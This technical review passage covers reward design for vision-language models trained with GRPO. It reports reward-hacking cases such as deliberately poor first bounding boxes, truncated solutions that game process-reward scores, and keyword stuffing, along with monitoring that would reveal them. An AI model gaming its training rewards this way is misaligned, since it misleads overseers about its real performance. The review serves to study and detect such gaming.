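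Their remedy is to calculate a separate advantage for each reward and then add the advantages. The rollout that passes one check now gets +1, and the one that passes both gets +2. They then rescale the totals over the whole batch, which keeps the size of the updates stable and preserves this difference.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether reward weights can make a model prioritize the harder goal. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems correctly and within 4,000 tokens. Keeping responses short was much easier, and the model learned it first at the expense of accuracy. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed this. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked, raising accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong responses also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

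The lesson probably carries over to images when grounding is easier than answering. Rewarding a good box only when the answer is also correct would then stop the model from increasing its box rewards at the expense of correct answers. But rollout C, which has a good box and a wrong answer, would no longer receive a reward for its box.

Normalising rewards separately within a group risks magnifying tiny differences between almost equally good boxes, as graded box rewards can also do. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) limits this problem by normalising over the whole batch. It keeps the grounding and answer scores separate because they have different scales, and gives grounding half the weight of the answer.

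Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, replace fixed weights with targets. Their method maximizes the answer and format reward on the condition that other scores reach a set average: 0.95 for reasoning that agrees with the answer, 0.95 for sentences that are true of the image, and 0.7 for boxes. Each score has its own advantage and its own weight. After every batch, the weight changes by

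0.05 × (target − average score in the batch)

If the average box score is 0.5, the weight on the box score rises by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Once the average exceeds its target, the weight falls, to zero if necessary. The first two scores count only for correct answers, because otherwise the model could meet the targets with wrong answers that are coherent and well described.

Kancheti and colleagues compared several rules on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using seven benchmarks of spatial questions.

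| Rule | Correct answers | Responses whose reasoning contradicts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Addition | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Multiplication | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate advantages, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate advantages, adjusted weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The multiplication formula isn't a grounding gate, so its poor result isn't good evidence against gating. It multiplies the answer score by the consistency score and then adds the box score, which counts whenever the format is right. A grounded wrong answer can therefore earn up to half the maximum reward, as can an ungrounded correct one. The two versions with separate advantages also include a reward for true sentences that the addition and multiplication versions lack. With consistency as the only additional reward, separate advantages reached 66.2%, so they seem to help somewhat on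 their own. According to a GPT-5.4 judge, the share of true visual claims rose from 72.7% with the answer reward to 86.0% with the full method, a much larger change than the 2 points in accuracy.

### Why one project dropped a six-part reward

Adding reward terms doesn't necessarily give a model better guidance. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B to correct its own bounding boxes. The model draws a box, receives the image with that box overlaid in red, and draws a revised one. It revises the box twice, so each response contains three boxes.

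Their first reward had six parts, covering improvement, convergence, efficiency, format, regression and stagnation, with 15 adjustable parameters. Training was unstable, and the parts partly cancelled each other out. The researchers replaced it with

reward = IoU of the last box + 0.1 × share of valid boxes

This made training stable. The theory of shaping suggests another reason to be careful with a reward for improvement. If the reward counts only changes after the first box, a model that goes from an IoU of 0.2 to 0.8 receives 0.6, while one that goes from 0.75 to 0.8 receives 0.05. This gives the model an incentive to start with a worse box. Counting the first box as an improvement from zero removes that incentive, because the changes then add up to the final IoU of 0.8 in both cases.

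Tripathy and Krishnan did observe deliberately poor first boxes, but the imitation stage caused them. They had built its examples by adding random errors to correct boxes, so the model learned to start with an error. When they started from the model's own mistakes instead, the problem went away.

The trained system's apparent gain over the original model was measured by picking the best of its three boxes for each image, which requires knowing the correct box. It got 82.0% of 505 test boxes right this way, counting an IoU of at least 0.5 as right, compared with 79.6% for the original model in a single attempt. Tripathy and Krishnan then scored the same responses with rules that a real user could apply.

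| Choice of box | After imitation | After imitation and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| First box | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Last box | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Stop when the box barely moves | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Box the model is most confident in | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Best box, chosen with the correct answer | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Every usable way of iterating performed worse than stopping at the first box. GRPO made iterating less harmful mainly by training the model to change its box less.

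The model couldn't identify the best of its boxes. When it was asked whether a box was correct, its confidence had a correlation of only about 0.22 with the box's IoU. It also made little use of the overlay. In one test, the researchers drew the *correct* box on the image in place of the model's own, and the average IoU of the GRPO-trained model's next box rose only from 0.67 to 0.68. Drawing a box in the wrong place lowered the average to 0.61, although the model didn't follow that box either.

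The study used one small model, 2,400 training examples and single objects, so a larger model or a separately trained verifier might do better. Still, it shows that a reward for the final box can teach a model to produce a plausible sequence of corrections without teaching it to recognize a correct one.

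## How models game step rewards during training

Early versions of TreeVGR and PreciseDoc-Reasoner wrote extra boxes, which is one example of reward hacking, also called reward gaming. Models have also exploited rewards for correcting a box and scores from a process reward model, and probably a reward for naming objects in the image.

### Poor first boxes that make corrections look better

In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B to locate parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug. Vision-language models often draw a box around the whole mug instead. With the paper's method, OP-HRG, the model draws a box around the mug and then one around the handle. It writes a short criticism of the handle's box, then keeps or revises that box.

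The reward has about a dozen parts. Three of them depend on how well the two handle boxes overlap the annotated one. If *I* is the IoU of the first box and *F* that of the final box, these three add up to

2*I* + 2*F* + improvement

In a test version of the reward, the improvement was 2*F* − 2*I* whenever the final box was better than the first. During training, the IoU of the first box rose for a while and then collapsed towards zero. Mehrab and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to draw poor first boxes because correcting them earned a larger reward.

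Nothing prevented this, because the sum is 2*I* + 2*F* + 2*F* − 2*I* = 4*F*, and the first box cancels out. A model that starts with a terrible box and corrects it gets the same reward as one that was right from the start, but no more. These terms therefore explain why the reward no longer discouraged a bad first box, but not why that box's IoU fell almost to zero. If the test version had also lacked the separate reward for the first box, the sum would have been 4*F* − 2*I*, and a worse first box would have increased the reward. But Mehrab and colleagues describe no such change.

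To fix this, they ran SAM3, a separate model that finds objects from short phrases, on every training question before training and recorded its IoU. They then measured improvement from the better of two boxes, SAM3's or the model's first. The table shows the three terms for two rollouts with the same final box, assuming SAM3 reaches an IoU of 0.7.

| First box | Final box | Without SAM3 | With SAM3 |
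|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 3.2 | 1.4 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 + 1.6 + 1.4 = 3.2 | 0.2 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 2.0 |

A poor first box now lowers the reward by 1.2 points. This protection is incomplete. The first box's score still cancels out once the box is better than SAM3's, and when SAM3 finds nothing, its IoU counts as zero. Similar improvement terms for the box's coordinates and for a point inside the part have no outside standard. Even so, the collapse did not recur.

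Tripathy and Krishnan also saw deliberately poor first boxes, but traced them to the examples their model had imitated. Mehrab and colleagues used no imitation stage, so the reward is the more likely cause in their model.

The correction step mattered little after training. On InstructPart, a test of part-level grounding, the finished model reached an average IoU of 75.6% with revision and 75.4% when Mehrab and colleagues asked it for a single box without revision. A version trained without criticism and revision reached 74.0%. Late in training, the model almost always kept its first box.

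*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a paper on training models to check images, argues that boxes have an advantage over written explanations because a rule can score them, and that scoring by rule inherently prevents reward hacking. OP-HRG is a counterexample, because the model exploited the way the reward combined the box measurements even though a formula measured every box correctly.

### Safe opening steps in URSA

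Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*, built URSA-8B, a model for mathematics problems with figures, and a checker of the same size. The checker is good at choosing among finished solutions. On MathVerse, URSA-8B answered 45.7% of questions correctly with one attempt, 50.1% with a majority vote among eight attempts, and 54.2% when the checker chose among the eight.

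Luo and colleagues tried two ways of using the same checker to provide rewards. One added its average step score to the answer reward, and the other scaled the credit for each step by that step's score. Both versions were less accurate than plain GRPO on 500 held-out questions. Responses also became shorter and had fewer steps.

In one published failure, a figure shows three adjacent angles in the ratio 2:3:4, and the bisectors of the outer two are 84° apart. The model restates these facts correctly in three steps, then takes two ninths of 84° and answers 18.66°. The right answer is 28°, because the 84° spans only six of the nine parts. The three restatements give a checker little to mark down, but they do almost nothing to solve the problem.

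Another published example shows why short responses can get higher rewards. The checker gave the seven steps of a wrong solution scores of 0.99, 0.94, 0.90, 0.46, 0.67, 0.65 and 0.47, which average 0.73. If the model had stopped after the third step and guessed, the average would have been 0.94, the same as for a correct seven-step solution to that problem.

Luo and colleagues trace this bias to the checker's training labels. They had labelled many steps by whether continuations from those steps reach the right answer, and few continuations do after the first mistake. The checker therefore learned to score late steps lower, and a model can avoid those low scores by stopping early.

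*CoLD* (2025) reports a different bias in process reward models for mathematics, which tend to give a longer step a higher score even when its content is the same. A model could exploit both biases by writing fewer but wordier steps.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the gaming of process reward models to summing step rewards, and propose using the minimum step reward instead. Padding a solution with safe steps then no longer raises its score. But using the minimum would not have prevented the shortening here, because the lowest score is 0.90 among the first three steps and 0.46 among all seven.

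### Penalizing sudden drops in the step scores

While the model was learning to exploit the step scores, the checker remained about as good at choosing among solutions and at spotting wrong ones. Luo and colleagues concluded that its relative judgements were more trustworthy than its absolute scores. Their remedy, PS-GRPO, therefore looks only for sudden drops between consecutive steps:

drop = (score of a step − score of the next step) / score of the step

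In the wrong solution above, the checker's score falls from 0.90 to 0.46, a drop of 49%. In the correct solution to the same problem, the largest drop is 10%. A right answer earns 1 if no drop reaches 30% and 0.5 if one does. A wrong answer earns 0, so safe opening steps can no longer raise its reward. This method compares the checker's scores only within a rollout, and GRPO then compares the rollouts' rewards as usual.

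If the checker flags only the badly grounded rollouts among A to D from the helmet example, their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which give advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The lucky guess in B still gets some reinforcement, but much less than the sound solution in A.

On six mathematics benchmarks, PS-GRPO raised URSA-8B's average from 54.7 to 58.2. Luo and colleagues report a relative gain of 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for plain GRPO on the same data, so the penalty added roughly 2 points. A larger penalty, which gave no reward for a right answer with a drop, did worse, averaging 56.3, about the same as plain GRPO. This larger penalty amounts to a strict gate. In PaLMR, by contrast, the strict gate did slightly better than softer rules.

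These results concern final answers and don't show whether the steps became more accurate. The rule also misses gradual declines, such as scores falling from 0.90 to 0.68, 0.51 and 0.38, because no single drop reaches 30%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a different remedy, used to train the model SophiaVL-R1. The training method estimates how much to trust the step scores and gradually shifts weight from them to rule-based rewards.

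### Naming objects to earn a reward for evidence

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared rewards of increasing complexity on the same task, using Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each question pairs an image with a request, and the model has to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The models first imitated 2,439 examples and then trained with GRPO on 649 more. Of the 320 test requests, 239 are harmless.

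The three rewards build on each other:

- The "outcome-only" reward looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it costs 3. Answering a harmless request earns 1.5 and refusing it costs 1.5.
- The "answer-aware" reward shrinks these amounts and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer.
- The "evidence-aware" reward also pays for words from a list of things visible in the image. It deducts points for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. A larger model prepared the lists before training, with about 19 entries per image.

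All three also include small adjustments for length and repetition.

After training, Qwen3-VL-235B judged the responses. It received the image, the request, the risk label and a reference response, and decided whether each response was an instance of reward hacking. Yao and colleagues calculated four measures from its judgements:

- The Reward Hacking Rate, or gaming rate, is the share of responses that the judge labels as hacking.
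- The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is the same share among responses that earn a higher training reward than the model's response to the same request before GRPO.
- The Reward-Oracle Gap is the average change in quality since before GRPO, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- The Worse Rate is the share of responses whose quality fell.

The table shows the gaming rates.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, keywords |
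|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models gamed the rewards less, but the 32B model still gamed them. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of its responses were worse than before GRPO. With the answer-aware reward, average quality rose slightly, by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of responses got worse.

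In several runs, including those of the 2B and 32B models with the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate was higher than the overall gaming rate. This shows that the rewards favour responses the judge rejects. Yao and colleagues take it as confirmation that training creates new failures, but the measure doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also a failure, so some of the failures it counts may be old ones that now earn slightly more.

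Checking evidence by keywords raised the gaming rate at every size, by between 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points. Yao and colleagues attribute this to keyword stuffing, in which the model names objects without using them in its reasoning. With the published weights, the two evidence terms are

bonus = 0.75 × √(share of the listed words that the response mentions)

deduction = 1.6 × share of the response's content words found in neither the list nor the reference

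Suppose a response has 20 content words. Ten come from the reference answer, ten are unsupported, and none is on a list of 19 words that earn a bonus. The deduction is 0.8 because half the words are unsupported. If the model adds ten words from the list, it earns a bonus of 0.54, and the deduction shrinks to 0.53 because only a third of the words are now unsupported. After a penalty of 0.1 for the extra length, the reward is 0.71 higher, although the response still contains every unsupported claim.

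The program also ignores how the model uses a word, so "the worker wears a helmet" and "the worker wears no helmet" earn the same credit for "helmet".

For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge that compares the response with the image and rates the response as grounded, partially grounded or not grounded. They instructed the judge to rate a refusal that merely lists objects in the image as not grounded. With this reward, the gaming rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable, and that an unreliable verifier does harm.

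### How well the evidence supports that conclusion

The largest improvement in the table, from the outcome-only to the answer-aware reward, provides little information about step rewards. The "outcome-only" reward depends only on whether the model refused, not on the content of its answer, as an ordinary outcome reward would. The "answer-aware" reward is closer to an ordinary one, so the relevant comparison for step rewards is between the last two columns.

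The outcome-only reward also favours refusal. In the GRPO training set, 234 of the 649 requests are risky. Before adjustments for length and repetition, a model that ignored the image and refused every request would average +0.12 points, while one that answered every request would average −0.12. Refusing has the higher expected score whenever the model's estimate of the chance of risk is above one in three. The high gaming rates in that column may therefore be specific to this scoring.

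The increases in the last column are small. On 320 requests, 2.2 percentage points is about seven responses, which could be due to chance. The rate rose at all four sizes, which makes chance less likely, although all four models faced the same requests. Yao and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a further check, in which they trained and tested the models again with borderline requests added. The 2B model's gaming rate was 30.6% with the answer-aware reward and 36.7% with keyword-checked evidence, a difference of about 31 responses out of 512.

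It is less certain that keyword stuffing caused the increase. The judge's instructions define hacking as needless refusals, generic or irrelevant answers, and responses that are too cautious to be helpful. The definition doesn't include invented evidence or lists of objects, and Yao and colleagues don't count how often the models stuffed keywords. The deduction could also explain the increase. If the list and the reference both contain "helmet", a model that truthfully writes "hard hat" loses points and may learn to say less about the image. The judge could then count its answers as hacking because they are generic, even if the model never stuffed keywords.

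The comparison between the two verifiers is weaker still, because the task also changed, from safety requests to charts. Yao and colleagues write that they kept the intervention fixed and varied only the verifier. Charts may offer fewer ways to game the reward, since the gaming rate there was already lower before the judge's score was added. The paper doesn't give the number of chart questions or the size of the model behind the fall from 10.0% to 8.5%, so readers can't tell how many responses changed.

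The same judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rewarded the chart model during training and evaluated it afterwards, with different instructions. If the judge tends to mark a certain kind of false claim as true, training could teach the model to make such claims, and the evaluation could miss them. For the safety task, Yao and colleagues deliberately kept the judge out of training. They acknowledge that the judge's biases may affect the measured rates, that they tested only one family of models, and that their work on tasks other than safety is unfinished.

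An experiment in PaLMR provides better evidence for their conclusion. It changed only the judge, and the gain over plain GRPO on MMMU disappeared with the less reliable one. However, the experiment measured accuracy and did not measure whether the model gamed the reward.

StructReward also uses a program to match text, and its models became more accurate. But it rewards matching steps only when the final answer is right, which leaves less room for keyword stuffing, and no experiment isolated the effect of its step reward. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't clearly contradict the finding about keywords.

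Yao and colleagues also tested whether the training algorithm affects gaming. They used an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the request. Across the 2B, 4B and 8B models, GRPO had gaming rates of 48% to 53%. RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, had rates of 67% to 68%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had a rate of 67.2% for the 2B model but 45.5% for the 8B model.

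They recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. In the 2B runs, however, GRPO was also the slowest to reach a high reward, so it may appear resistant partly because it had learned less of the exploit by the time training ended.

### Monitoring that would have revealed the gaming

In all three studies, the model could raise its reward without giving a better answer, by changing the quality of its own starting point, the number of steps it wrote, or the words it mentioned. A rising total reward was therefore not evidence of progress, and each exploit called for a different measurement.

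Mehrab and colleagues published a separate plot of the first box's IoU for OP-HRG, which was enough to show the collapse. The total could not have shown it, because the three overlap terms always added up to 4*F*. The final box's accuracy might not have shown it either, since a model can place the first box badly and still place the final one well.

For URSA, the useful measurements for detecting gaming were accuracy on held-out questions, response length and the number of steps. Accuracy had to be compared with a plain GRPO run, because a model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than it would have without the step reward. The average step score of wrong answers would have been a more direct warning, because a rise during training means the model is getting better at earning credit for steps that don't solve the problem.

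For the safety task, measuring the refusal rate on harmless requests would have exposed the outcome-only reward's bias without a judge. Yao and colleagues recommend tracking the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate during training, which requires a judge more reliable than the reward. To detect keyword stuffing, a program could count the listed objects in each response, and people could check a sample of responses to see whether the statements about those objects are true and relevant. If the count rises while the share of true and relevant statements falls, the model is probably stuffing keywords.

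These measurements are easy to choose once someone knows the exploit. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that detectors tuned to a fixed collection of known exploits can miss new ones. They recommend training separate models to search for new exploits and testing the detectors against what those models find.

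## Whether the judgement depends on the rewarded grounding

Developers reward a model for locating the worker to improve its judgement about the helmet. But a model can locate the worker, describe the helmet correctly and still base its answer on something else. Researchers use "faithfulness" for three properties that matter here, and rewarding one does not ensure the others.

### Three meanings of faithfulness

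Visual accuracy means the steps describe the image correctly. Answer consistency means the answer agrees with the steps. Causal reliance means the answer depends on the steps, so different steps could have led to a different answer. Suppose the worker in the photograph is wearing a red helmet, and the model has to say whether he is wearing one.

| Written step | Answer | True of the image? | Agrees with the answer? | Does the answer depend on it? |
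|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red helmet covers his head | no | yes | no | unknown |
| His head is bare | no | no | yes | unknown |
| A red helmet covers his head | yes | yes | yes | unknown |

Anyone with the photograph can fill in the first two properties, but nobody can determine the third from a single response. Testing it requires an intervention, such as replacing the sentence in the last row with "his head is bare" and letting the model finish. If the model still answers yes, its answer did not depend on the sentence.

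Rewarding accurate boxes or descriptions encourages the first property, and rewarding agreement encourages the second. Both give the last row full reward whether or not the model used what it wrote. Evidence-RL comes closer to the third property because it hides parts of the image during training, but this tests whether the model relies on an image region, not on a written step. The gap between producing good grounding and relying on it can be large. After the sufficient-component method had rewarded a model for good crops, replacing them with wrong ones lost only seven correct answers out of 191.

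### Misleading captions and false starts

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) ran interventions of this kind on five models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL. The questions came from five benchmarks of counting and spatial relations. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer and wrote a sentence that implied it. In one test, they put the sentence before the question as a caption, for example that the lamp is not above the table. In the other, they put it at the start of the model's own reasoning, which the model then had to continue.

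Both kinds of false text lowered accuracy substantially. An empty caption ("This is an image.") changed little and a correct caption raised accuracy, so the extra text alone was not the cause. The models weren't simply unsure either, because when Zhao and colleagues added "I'm not sure" as an option, the models chose it in at most about 12% of cases on average. Adding the option mostly lowered accuracy.

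The five models reacted differently to a false start. VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 tended to follow it to the wrong answer, and the probability they gave the correct option dropped close to zero. Adding "but I think" after the false start restored much of that probability, so the information from the image was still available to them. SpaceR and ViGoRL kept more of their accuracy, but often by giving an answer that contradicted what they had just written. Relying on the written reasoning made VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 less accurate, so causal reliance is useful only if the steps are accurate.

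False text can also change where a model draws its boxes. Another test gave models 9,602 object descriptions and had them draw a box around each object while a caption hinted at the wrong side of the image. The average IoU fell by 6% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 39% for SpaceR and 52% for Video-R1. Starting the reasoning with false text cut SpaceR's average IoU by 80%. A model that draws accurate boxes on ordinary training questions may still draw them in the wrong place when the text is misleading.

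### Answers that contradict the reasoning

In one published example, ViGoRL is asked whether some books or some shelves are closer to the camera. The books are closer, but a caption supplied with a warning that it might be wrong places them in the background. Every step of ViGoRL's reasoning includes coordinates, covering five positions in the image, and supports the shelves, but its final answer is "books". An outcome reward would give this response full credit because the final answer is correct.

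Zhao and colleagues used a judge model, Qwen3-32B, to measure how often this happens. The judge compares the last conclusion in the reasoning with the final answer, regardless of whether either is correct. They use "faithfulness" only in this sense and state that the measure doesn't test what happens inside the model.

The judge is fairly reliable. Two other judge models, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B, gave the same verdict as Qwen3-32B on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the benchmark. Eight people also labelled 600 responses from ViGoRL and SpaceR, with three people per response. All three people agreed on 92.3% of the responses, and the judge matched the majority on 91.8%. It was somewhat too strict, marking 65.3% of the responses as consistent when people marked 70.8%. By the human labels, about 29% of the answers contradicted their reasoning. Two thirds of this sample contained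 a false start, so the rate for ordinary questions could be lower. But the models that best resisted false text were also the least consistent, even on ordinary questions.

### ViGoRL without its reasoning

In a third intervention, Zhao and colleagues inserted a short, uninformative passage in place of the reasoning, so that the model answered immediately. This also removed all of ViGoRL's coordinates, because it had learned to attach a point in the image to every reasoning step. ViGoRL's accuracy rose on all five benchmarks.

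| Benchmark | Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ViGoRL with reasoning | ViGoRL without reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | 55.25% | 53.27% | 54.55% | +1.28 |
| CV-Bench | 78.60% | 82.29% | 83.81% | +1.52 |
| Spatial-MM, one or two objects | 69.99% | 70.37% | 71.34% | +0.97 |
| Spatial-MM, several steps | 61.17% | 55.99% | 61.17% | +5.18 |
| WhatsUp | 96.89% | 94.43% | 96.71% | +2.28 |

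ViGoRL scored below the original model on three of the five benchmarks when it used its reasoning. Without the reasoning, it matched the original model on the multi-step Spatial-MM questions and came within 0.2 points of it on WhatsUp.

The largest gain, 5.18 points, amounts to only about 16 questions, and Zhao and colleagues describe ViGoRL's changes as minimal. Still, ViGoRL's accuracy also rose on all three additional benchmarks. The other four models gained on some benchmarks and lost on others. Without reasoning, all five models were less certain of their answers, even where they were more accurate.

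ViGoRL therefore did not need its written coordinates on these questions. A wrong step could still lead to a wrong answer, so this doesn't show that the coordinates have no effect when they are present. The test also removed the words along with the coordinates, so it can't separate their effects.

The result also does not apply directly to models rewarded for accurate locations. Sarch and colleagues rewarded ViGoRL only for its answer and format and never scored whether its coordinates were right, although Zhao and colleagues describe its rewards as spatially anchored.

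### Accuracy rises while consistency falls

To see whether training causes the contradictions, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions, adding 2,100 geometry problems in some runs. They rewarded the answer and its format, so the reward did not depend on whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the reasoning agreed with the answer less often, even on ordinary questions.

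They then added text, some of it misleading, to the training questions. Each spatial or counting question had a 10% chance of coming with each of four additions: a correct caption, a wrong caption, a correct start to the reasoning or a wrong start. They included correct text so that the model wouldn't learn to distrust all added text. Accuracy with wrong captions rose almost to its normal level, but wrong starts to the reasoning remained harder to resist, and consistency still declined.

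Results also varied widely between random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine the order of the data and the sampled responses. This variation was sometimes larger than the effect of changing the training data, so a difference of a few points between two single runs is weak evidence.

### Rewarding consistency

In another run, a correct answer received a reward only if a Qwen3 judge found that the reasoning agreed with it. This kept the reasoning and answers consistent, but the model followed misleading text too readily.

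Combining the gate with the misleading training text made this worse. Training became unstable, and the model often collapsed into copying whatever text it received. In one example, the question asks what lies between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The caption wrongly names celery sticks, and the model repeats this in both its reasoning and its answer, which are therefore consistent but false. A model trained on the same misleading text without the gate wrote its own description of the image and correctly answered carrot sticks.

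Zhao and colleagues suspect that the gate made copying too rewarding. Half of the added captions and starts are correct, so a model that copies them is right half the time. Its reasoning always matches, so its average reward is 0.5 with or without the gate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that examines the image is right 60% of the time, and its reasoning matches in 80% of those cases. Its average reward is 0.60 without the gate, which is more than copying gets, but 0.48 with the gate, which is slightly less.

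### How closed models compare

Zhao and colleagues gave the same tests to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. False text lowered these models' accuracy less than that of the open models, and their answers agreed with their reasoning much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on all the benchmarks. The open models' weaknesses are therefore not inherent in the task.

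The comparison isn't exact. Outsiders can't write the beginning of a closed model's reasoning, so the researchers used the prompt to tell these models to start from the false text. They also left out responses that gave no answer. The judge saw only the reasoning the models wrote on request, not any hidden reasoning before it.

The closed models still made some of the same mistakes. Given a caption claiming that an image contained no bananas, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four in the image, but treated the question as a logic puzzle based on the caption and answered zero. Its count was correct, so a reward for perception would not have penalized it.

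### Hazards that models see but judge safe

The banana case is a single example. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model perceives correctly but judges incorrectly, and traced where in the model the information is lost.

Their benchmark, SSU-Bench, includes 60 pairs of images. The two images in a pair come with the same request and differ only in one small edited region, which makes the request safe with one image and unsafe with the other. For example, the edit might turn a traffic light red or add a crack to a helmet. The model answers a yes-or-no question about whether the image and request are safe together, and a separate perception question about the edit itself, such as whether the traffic light is red.

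Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B together judged 78 unsafe images to be safe. In 61 of those cases, the model still answered the perception question correctly. A habit of answering yes doesn't explain this, because in 54 of the 61 cases the model also answered correctly for the safe image.

Counting both images in each pair gives the following totals for the three models.

| | Both safety verdicts right | At least one wrong |
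|---|---|---|
| Both perception answers right | 65 | 82 |
| At least one wrong | 1 | 32 |

The models almost never judged a pair correctly without perceiving it correctly, but correct perception was often not enough. Of the 147 pairs they perceived correctly, they judged only 65 (44%) correctly. If a reward made perception perfect and this share stayed the same, the number of correctly judged pairs would rise from 66 to about 80 out of 180. In ViEBench, some models also found the right region but answered wrongly.

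### Three stages of a safety verdict

A model processes its input in a series of layers. After each layer, every image patch and every word has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer reads. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied hidden states from the run with the safe image into the run with the unsafe one, and measured how much of the safe verdict returned:

recovery = (*P* after copying − *P* unsafe) / (*P* safe − *P* unsafe)

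*P* is the probability that the model calls the input safe. If *P* is 0.9 for the safe image and 0.1 for the unsafe one, and copying raises *P* for the unsafe image to 0.7, recovery is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

In early layers, the edited region carries the difference between the verdicts. Copying its states gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.02 for the same number of random patches. In middle layers, the text after the image carries this difference, with a peak recovery of 0.59 to 0.94. The text is identical in both runs, so its states can differ only because of information from the image. Finally, the verdict moves to the last input token, from which the model produces its answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, this happens at layer 44 of 64.

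Blocking connections confirmed that much of the image's effect on the verdict passes through the text after the image. Blocking the last token's direct connections to the image patches left at least 92% of the gap between the two verdicts, while blocking that text's connections to the patches left only 24% to 56%.

When models saw a hazard but missed it when judging safety, information about it was mostly lost between the first two stages. The edited region's states changed as much as in correctly judged pairs. The states of the text after the image changed only 9% to 20% as much when the model was asked whether the request was safe, but 75% to 85% as much when the same model was asked the perception question about the same detail.

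Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then strengthened this link without any training by increasing the text's attention to the image patches most likely to signal a hazard. The number of correctly judged pairs rose from 66 to 93. The models had previously detected 59 hazards but still judged both images safe. With the added attention, they flagged 32 of these hazards, compared with 18 for the best comparison method.

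In a case much like the helmet example, Gemma-3 answered a question about wearing a white helmet for a downhill bike ride by calling the helmet a good choice, although it was damaged. When the researchers shifted the model's hidden states in the direction associated with unsafe verdicts, its answer warned against wearing the helmet and pointed out the damage.

### What this implies for perception rewards

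A reward that covers only perception, like the one for PEARL's checklist, could leave this failure uncorrected. A reward for the verdict covers the later stages, but it can't show which stage failed.

This is an inference, because Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues trained no models with rewards. They also studied immediate yes-or-no verdicts, whereas a model that first writes "the helmet is cracked" puts the hazard into the text, which might keep the model from losing it where it otherwise would. One result supports this. On a separate set of 57 pairs, in which the request changed instead of the image, replacing the image with a caption barely changed the number of correct pairs for two models and cut it from 28 to 24 for the third. But the model would have to mention the crack without a question pointing to it, and then rely on what it wrote.

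The benchmark is small and its images are artificial. Two newer open models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, showed the same pattern. They correctly perceived 47 of the 56 unsafe images that they judged safe.

### Accurate descriptions and correct answers

None of this makes visual accuracy unimportant. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label 7,000 responses from seven open vision-language models to visual puzzles, mathematics and university-level questions. For each behaviour, they calculated

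lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

| Behaviour | Accuracy when present | Accuracy when absent | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual claims are accurate | 87.8% | 26.9% | +60.9 points |
| Response mentions specific image content | 52.6% | 55.9% | −3.3 points |

Responses that described the image correctly were much more likely to reach the right answer, but merely mentioning the image was common and almost unrelated to success. A reward for naming objects or writing coordinates, without checking them, therefore encourages mentioning the image, whether or not the description is correct. Models trained to reason at length ignored relevant image content less often than other models (36.0% of responses against 47.4%) but invented visual details more often (24.7% against 18.0%).

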